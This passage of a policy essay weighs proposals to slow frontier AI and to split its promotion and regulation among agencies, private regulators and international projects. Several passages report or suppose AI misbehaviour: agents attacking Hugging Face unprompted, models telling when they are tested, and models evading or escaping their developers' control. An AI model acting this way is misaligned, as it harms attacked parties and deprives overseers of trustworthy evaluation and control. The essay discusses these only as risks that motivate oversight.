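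OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it. But in an early count, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter was too soft. If engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. He also doubts that security measures could restrain a machine that improves itself. If he is right, extra time to develop those measures would be worth little.

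Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that the ability to slow down is a good way to deal with that risk. They remain uncertain, but favour preparing now through policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. This is a reasonable answer to Collingridge, since preparation is easier to reverse than either a ban or an escaped model.

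### Amodei's slowdown

In September, Amodei called for slowing down immediately, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

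He wants companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly, without halting training. His plan gives different people a say at each step:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
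3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei gives no date or test for ending the slowdown. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. Most of his plan is therefore a safeguard. But he also wants time for the public to deliberate about how society uses AI, which is closer to slowing AI so that people can adapt.

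In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a speed limit on AI that builds AI. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he proposes a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps to build the next one, and the responsible agency could extend that wait at its discretion. Unless the law said what would justify an extension, a short wait could become an open-ended pause.

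Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. If the company considers the model safe for internal use, its researchers can still use it for safety and security work. This is differential technological development within one company. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and plans to wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. This is a conditional pause, though Anthropic itself decides whether the condition is met.

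### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want a permanent ban as well as a pause. Their bill of 23 September, as described in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, would ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. It defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by scientists, would enforce the ban. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty".

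The definition had already changed once. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. That wording could arguably have banned models already on sale.

The part about disempowering humanity is a safeguard by both tests. The part about exceeding human performance is harder to place, because it would ban a superintelligent machine even if it were harmless. Supporters could answer that nobody can reliably check whether such a machine is harmless, since models increasingly recognise tests. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that, about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested. The ban would then have the same justification as the building line in Boston harbour. But that reasoning would not justify a ban that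 could never end, whatever scientists learned.

The pause covers many more systems. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that it would apply to systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would begin at once and end when the Department of AI was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. The bill would outlaw systems that could help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions.

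The pause would therefore end once a working department existed, whether or not AI had become safe. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by having the department write weak rules. Senators who wanted the pause to continue could refuse to confirm the department's leaders. A pause that ended when models passed a named safety test would be harder to manipulate, but someone would first have to develop a test that works.

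The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several AI company employees supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. Even after the Democrats' victory in November, the president could stop it with a veto.

### Would a slowdown lose the race?

Trump objects that the United States leads China and should stay ahead. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September. Jay Clayton, whom he chose to run the White House Super Intelligence Force, reportedly has the job of protecting that lead. If AI gives one country a decisive military or economic advantage, a slowdown that binds only Americans could give that advantage to China.

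Amodei accepts much of this. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and do more to stop model theft. His company, Anthropic, argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient in frontier models. A country that is a year ahead can use some of that time to work on safety and still be first.

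In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make this objection weak. He wants Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. This is a good question because fear of China can't be the reason to reject a pause that China has joined.

Export controls may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's call as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. Chinese officials have some reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by people who also want to deny China chips.

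Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, gives the strongest reply to Trump. He fears that no country will win a race to the bottom. Being first helps a country only if it can control what it has built.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar problem among American companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table gives invented payoffs for two companies.

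| | Company B slows | Company B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company A slows** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 by racing. B is in the same position, so both race and get 4, although both would prefer 8. OpenAI's own rules reflect something like this. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 the company reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

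Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, doubts that AI companies need to slow down together. In September he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed work, so companies can evidently slow down on their own. A company also has selfish reasons not to sell a product that attacks its customers.

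Supporters of regulation reply that a company will usually end a delay too soon, because everyone benefits from the delay but the company pays for it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. That is too harsh given this autumn's delays, but the companies still choose when to stop and restart. Elon Musk's version of pacing would restrain them even less. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expects research to continue while companies withhold new abilities from the public, which would leave them free to use AI to build better AI.

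### Checking on rivals

A company would be more willing to slow down if it could check that its rivals were doing so. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expects to slow or pause if others near the frontier do the same "in a verifiable manner".

The checks don't have to be perfect. In the example, racing is worth 2 more than slowing. If a regulator fined cheats 10 and caught a quarter of them, the expected fine would be 2.5, and each company would do better to slow down. Amodei's embedded evaluators might well catch that share of cheats, and a government could impose the fine.

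Nobody can fine China in the same way, and Beijing is unlikely to admit American evaluators to its laboratories. Inspectors would have to rely on what they could see from outside or what both sides agreed to count. Large training runs need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide completely. But more efficient methods can reduce the computing needed, so any computing threshold would have to fall over time.

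Inspectors would also find it easier to locate equipment than to learn what its owners intend to do with it, a problem that worried the atomic consultants in 1946. Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on purpose, since it allows researchers to use a new model to improve safety but not to make the next model more capable. An evaluator working with those researchers might be able to tell the difference, but a foreign inspector counting chips could not. An agreement with China would therefore probably have to limit all large training runs, including those that would have made AI safer.

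## How can the two tasks be divided among institutions?

A limit on training runs would need somebody to enforce it, just as a subsidy for medical AI would need somebody to choose who gets the money. A government could give both jobs to one body or divide them. Four measures help to compare the options:

- **Expertise.** Do the people who judge a model understand it?
- **Conflict of goals.** Does success at one task make officials worse at the other?
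- **Democratic control.** Can voters tell who chose the direction, and remove them?
- **Emergency speed.** How soon can somebody stop a dangerous model?

| Arrangement | Expertise | Conflict of goals | Democratic control | Emergency speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agency with both tasks | High | Severe | Weak, because outsiders can't see which goal decided a case | Fast, unless promoters hesitate |
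| One agency with an internal wall | High, if safety staff can still use the agency's research | Milder, but the same people run both sides | Weak | Fast, unless the shared leaders hesitate |
| Separate regulator and promoter | The regulator must find its own experts | Low inside each agency | Better, because each answers for one task | Fast, if the regulator already has emergency powers |
| A legislature that sets direction and a regulator that applies it | Depends on who advises the legislature | Low | Strongest | Slow for anything the law didn't foresee |
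| A joint international project | High for the models it builds | Severe, because it judges its own work | Weak, because voters are far from the decisions | Fast for its own models, slow if governments must vote |

South Korea's science ministry comes close to handling both tasks, while the EU AI Office assigns them to different units. Separating the tasks within one institution can fail, as it did with Japan's nuclear regulator. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a parliamentary inquiry found collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Japan set up a separate regulator in 2012 and restricted its staff from moving back to the ministries that promoted nuclear power.

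Britain has used the fourth arrangement for research on human embryos. A 1990 law lists the purposes that such research may serve and forbids keeping an embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses particular projects and clinics. When scientists wanted to prevent some inherited diseases by using a donor's mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy), the authority had experts review the safety of the technique, but it had no power to approve the treatment. In February 2015, Parliament voted to allow it, and the authority licensed the first clinic in March 2017.

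Members of Parliament decided whether the purpose was acceptable, and specialists decided whether the clinic was competent. Germany's constitutional court accepted roughly the same division in the Kalkar case. But two years is a very long time in AI, so this arrangement suits choices about purpose much better than emergencies. The legislature therefore has to give the regulator emergency powers in advance.

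### Why two advocates may find more than one judge

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a reason to prefer two people with opposite tasks, as in a trial, to the neutral body that people usually want to weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers. Their argument concerns how hard people will look for evidence, and it doesn't depend on anyone being biased.

Suppose a government can restrict a new AI model, subsidise it or leave it alone. If it has evidence only of danger, it should restrict the model. If it has evidence only of an unusual public benefit, it should subsidise the model. With evidence of both, or of neither, it should leave the model alone. Each search takes $21,000 worth of effort and has a 30% chance of finding something. The government can't tell how hard anyone searched, so it can only base rewards on the final decision. (These numbers are invented.)

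First, the government hires two advocates. One looks for dangers and gets $100,000 if the government restricts the model. That happens only if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, and the probability of this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. Her expected reward is therefore $21,000, just enough to make the search worthwhile. The same is true of the advocate who looks for benefits.

Now suppose one investigator is assigned both searches and gets $100,000 if the government either restricts or subsidises the model. If she does both, she has a 42% chance of the reward, which is just enough to cover her effort. If she looks for dangers and stops, she has a 30% chance and comes out $9,000 ahead on average. The second search leaves her worse off because it might find something that cancels out what she found in the first.

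| Who searches | Reward for a favourable decision | Searches carried out | Expected cost to the government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two advocates | $100,000 each | Both | $42,000 |
| One investigator | $100,000 | One | $30,000 |
| One investigator | $175,000 | Both | $73,500 |

Suppose each search takes effort *K* and has a chance *x* of success. An advocate then needs a reward of *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)], while the single investigator needs *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)]. If *x* is 50% or more, no reward of this kind will make her do both searches.

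Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, add that searches take time. If the advocate looking for dangers finds something early, her opponent can no longer win a subsidy. At best he can get the government to leave the model alone, so he will give up unless the government also pays him for that outcome. The government spends less if the advocates take turns and it sets the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found. European governments do something similar with their budgets, where spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Taking turns does make decisions slower.

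The argument favours having a promoter and a separate regulator, with someone else to decide between them. A minister or legislature could hear the promoter's case for supporting a kind of AI and then the regulator's case against it. But Beniers and colleagues use a version in which nobody can forge or hide evidence. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models and can spend far more than a regulator on presenting it. An advocate for safety therefore needs a legal right to see test results and enough staff to understand them.

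### Advice, research money and purchases

A legislature that decides between advocates also needs someone to explain the technology. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to do this in 1972. The office worked for Congress rather than the president. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The office produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors.

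For each major study, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, including people who disagreed with each other. The reports usually set out options and their likely effects instead of recommending one. In its 1988 report on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space, the office found a significant chance that the system's software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. Such findings could influence Congress, but the office couldn't stop a project or fund an alternative.

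The office closed in 1995, after Republicans won both chambers and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own budget. It cost about $22 million a year. Critics said its work duplicated that of other bodies and that major studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late. Some conservatives also thought it leaned left, partly because of its reports on missile defence. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen it by funding it again. The Government Accountability Office has since built up a technology team that does some of the same work.

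In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) thinks Congress is unprepared to write AI laws and proposes a temporary commission of legislators, former officials, developers and independent experts. It would first report within six months. A temporary body could start sooner than a revived office, and its report would reach Congress while members were drafting laws. But it would then disband, and Congress would still need advice about later models. Baird also wants some steps taken immediately, such as embedding independent reviewers in AI companies, so the commission needn't be a reason for delay.

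Governments can also steer AI development by funding research through a body separate from the regulator. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) lets its programme directors back risky projects that other funders might avoid. In 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. The original plan included a "gatekeeper" that would check another AI's actions against a model of the world before allowing them, for example in an electricity grid. If this worked, a regulator could set standards that nobody can meet today, though ARIA itself can't make companies use the result.

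ARIA does less well on democratic control. Its directors choose the research, and Parliament exempted it from freedom of information requests. Weak democratic control is more acceptable in a body that can only award funding than in one that can close a company.

Government purchasing can move faster than regulation. The US transportation department spent years postponing its rule on airbags, but in the mid-1980s the agency that buys cars for the federal government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with airbags for drivers. This gave Ford a guaranteed customer and let people see how airbags worked on the road. A government could similarly buy only AI systems that keep a complete activity log, though companies that didn't want its business could ignore the condition.

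Politicians can also use government purchasing to express views that they couldn't easily put into a licence. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "ideologically neutral". A buyer with billions of dollars to spend can also influence what private customers get, because developers would rather not maintain two versions of a model. So government buyers need to publish their conditions too, even though they can't give developers orders.

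### Splitting up the regulator's own work

A separate regulator must still decide what counts as safe, build the tests and run them. According to Bloomberg, the White House was considering a FINRA-like body for AI in July 2026, three days after Hassabis proposed one. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that such a body needs to keep those three jobs apart and fund each separately.

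| Job | Who would do it | Who would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define what "safe" and "tested" mean | A standards process independent of AI companies | Neutral sources outside the industry |
| Build shared testing tools | An engineering group such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks | AI companies |
| Evaluate the models | Public-interest institutions, such as RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Sources not specified, but companies' multi-year funding commitments would come with guaranteed access |

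Their main warning comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. A FINRA-style body would also take money from the companies it judged. FINRA's board has more public governors than industry ones, but the public governors can have conflicts of interest too.

Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluators to have guaranteed access to models that companies use only internally. Companies now decide what to show evaluators, usually one release at a time. A body with access to every frontier model before release would be a major target for spies, so the plan includes secrecy rules from the start. The public would see ratings, companies would see confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would see the details of dangerous abilities.

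The proposal favors certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring over certifying a single test result, because models change quickly. It acknowledges that early evaluations would deserve only provisional confidence. Allied governments and public-interest groups would get seats, and some of the money would fund studies of effects on rights such as privacy. These additions would make the body more legitimate but also give its members more to disagree about.

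The plan handles conflicts over money better than conflicts over method. Whoever builds the measuring tools affects what people can measure. If companies pay for tests of cyberattacks but not for tests of deception, even a neutral standard on deception would be hard to enforce. Some public funding for the tools would help. The plan also does not specify who could order a company to stop, so it needs a regulator with legal powers alongside it.

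### Private regulators with public licences

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose another way to obtain expertise. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every company that makes such cars must buy the services of one of them.
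4. The private regulators compete on cost and convenience, and companies can switch between them.
5. The government checks the results and can suspend or cancel a regulator's licence.

One private regulator might analyse driving data to spot dangerous behaviour, while another might require changes to the car's software. The hope is that competition will attract investment in better ways of checking AI. Government engineers, Hadfield and Clark argue, have neither the money nor the incentive to invent them. Elected officials would still choose the goal, which is more democratic than letting the industry write its own standards. (Hadfield advised OpenAI at the time, and Clark co-founded Anthropic.)

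FINRA has no competitor, but Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, considers competition between private regulators essential, because a government can credibly threaten to close one if its customers have others to go to. She accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, but points out that a regulator that loses its licence loses all its customers. She thinks private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, and perhaps less so.

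That reply depends on the government noticing when a private regulator is lax. The government could count accidents involving self-driving cars, but it would have few or no catastrophes to count. Suppose a lax regulator has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them causes one in ten years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If a careful regulator had five clients with a 0.1% annual risk each, that chance would be about 95%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the government still couldn't confidently tell whether its regulator was lax or careful.

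The government could instead test the private regulators, for instance by giving them models with hidden dangers to find, but it would need some of the expertise it was trying to buy. Hadfield and Clark recognise the danger of weak oversight, citing the credit-rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX. They also warn that a field with only two or three companies can't support several competing regulators, which could be a problem for frontier AI. The scheme therefore looks more promising for products such as hiring software, which many companies make and whose mistakes are common enough to measure. But California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act would both use private verifiers to guard against much rarer disasters.

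For emergencies, Hadfield has a different proposal, which she first made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them, and tell the government confidentially how they trained and tested them. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties. If officials suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model, perhaps within minutes if their software checked the register automatically. This would be an effective way to withdraw a product, but it would not stop a model that had escaped from its developer's computers.

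### What the Supreme Court did to independence

Many proposals assume that a regulator can resist the president. The Supreme Court made that much harder on 29 June 2026, when it held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress couldn't stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without a good reason. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had protected them.

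The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that this power includes issuing binding rules for private parties, judging cases inside an agency and suing on behalf of the government. The ruling formally applies only to the FTC, but the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions in the same way. An AI commission that could order companies to stop training a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power.

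In another case that day, the Court did protect the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, citing what it called a distinct historical tradition. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should have such an exemption. A new AI agency could hardly claim such a tradition. Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise not to dismiss members of his proposed commission without cause, but notes that nobody could enforce the promise.

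This weakens the case for separate agencies. If the president can dismiss both the promoter and the regulator, both answer to him, and he could tell the regulator to stop objecting. Separate agencies would still help, because each one's staff would have only one task and a change of orders would be easier to notice. But they would offer less protection than they did when commissioners could refuse such an order and keep their jobs.

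Giving a task to a private body wouldn't easily shield it from presidential control. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA, the private regulator of brokerage firms, probably couldn't expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. Private regulators need a government agency to supervise them, and the president can now probably dismiss that agency's leaders.

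Congress can protect bodies that only advise. An office like the one it closed in 1995 answers to legislators and gives companies no orders, so the ruling shouldn't affect it. Congress can also control how an agency makes decisions. It could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to approve an action, according to the Congressional Research Service. With seats divided between the parties, a supermajority rule would give the minority a say, but it would also slow the agency and might stop it from acting at all.

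Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Congress may struggle to take powers back from these agencies because a president would probably veto the law. This is a good reason to limit a new agency's powers from the start.

### Joint international projects

A joint international project combines development and safety at the largest scale, as the atomic authority proposed in 1946 would have done. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which 12 countries founded in 1954 because none of them could easily afford large particle accelerators alone.

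In *CERN for AI* (2024), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European-led laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, which non-EU countries such as Britain and Canada could join. It would pool computing power and researchers now spread across many small European projects, and would try to make AI more reliable as well as more capable. The think tank estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, several times what CERN spends.

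Such a laboratory could give European governments the first-hand knowledge of frontier models that their regulators lack. It could also set its own safety rules without worrying about investors. But private companies would still compete with it, and governments that had spent €30 billion would expect results. Its directors would have much the same conflict of goals as the AEC's commissioners, unless an outside regulator could stop the laboratory's work.

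The comparison with CERN is also weaker than it looks. CERN's founding agreement bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. A frontier AI laboratory would produce work useful to armies and dangerous to publish, so its members would have to agree on who could see it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) raises related objections to a joint safety project. Companies might not give the project access to their best models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

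Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would enforce a ban on everyone else, including their own companies, but narrow systems such as medical tools would still be allowed. The consortium would work under tight security, put safety first and share the benefits among its members.

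This plan would remove the race between companies, which a European laboratory could not do. The consortium could wait a year without a competitor overtaking it. As under the atomic plan of 1946, inspectors also wouldn't have to judge the purpose of a large training run outside the consortium, because any such run would be banned. But the plan works only if every country able to train such models joins or submits to the ban. Its authors say they do not address whether such a ban is politically feasible.

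A different danger of exclusivity is that nobody outside the consortium could check it by building a rival model. If its scientists wrongly concluded that a system was safe, outsiders might lack the knowledge to object. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that a milder form of centralisation, combining the West's efforts, would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project. That worry applies even more strongly to a global monopoly.

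A consortium could reduce this danger by hiring a second team solely to find faults and giving it a separate budget and the right to report directly to member governments. That would restore the opposing advocates, although both teams would still depend on the same governments for money.

### A clause that widens the power and then ends it

A national legislature could let its regulator do little in normal times and more in an emergency. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments take a long time to build the capacity to govern AI well, so they may run out of time if they wait for certainty. A legislature can write emergency powers into law in advance and still make them difficult to use.

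Suppose a five-member AI commission can already set safety standards and stop individual dangerous models. The following clause would also let it temporarily slow automated AI research.

A law could let the Commission temporarily limit the computing power that each frontier developer uses for AI research carried out by AI systems. The same limit would apply to every frontier developer, whatever products it makes. At least four members would first have to find in writing that independent tests, repeated by a second team, show that a frontier model can evade its developer's control or materially help a person to kill more than 50 people; that developers' use of AI systems to build more capable models is likely to increase that danger within 12 months; and that safety standards and orders against individual models cannot adequately reduce it. Within seven days, the Commission would have to publish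 its finding, the unclassified evidence and the safety condition that would end the limit. It would have to give any classified evidence to the responsible committees of Congress. The limit would end after 90 days, or sooner if developers met the condition. Congress could renew it by law, for up to 180 days at a time, if the Commission made a new finding. The Commission could not impose another limit on substantially the same evidence. A developer could challenge the finding in court, but the limit would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

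If the commission acted on 1 March, it would have to publish its reasons by 8 March, and the limit would end on 30 May unless Congress renewed it. The commission couldn't favour vaccines over advertising or exempt a company the president liked. The commission could control the pace of development, but only to reduce a named danger and only until developers met a safety condition, so its power is a safeguard under both the aim test and the path test.

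Four votes out of five would be hard to get quickly, but that matters less because the commission could still use its ordinary power to stop a particular model immediately. A president could dismiss members who refused to impose a limit, although replacing them would normally require the Senate's consent.

The rule on expiry is the most important part. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can renew an emergency every year unless Congress ends it. Congress originally planned to do that without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such measures unconstitutional in 1983, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes enough votes to override a veto. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has outlasted seven presidents. In Britain, by contrast, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse after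 seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

A limit that ends automatically could lapse while the danger was as great as ever, if Congress were deadlocked on 30 May or the president vetoed the renewal. A company could also wait for the limit to lapse. Legislators could allow one 30-day extension if a court confirmed that the evidence still supported the finding. But if the commission could keep extending the limit by itself, it would have permanent control over the pace of AI research.
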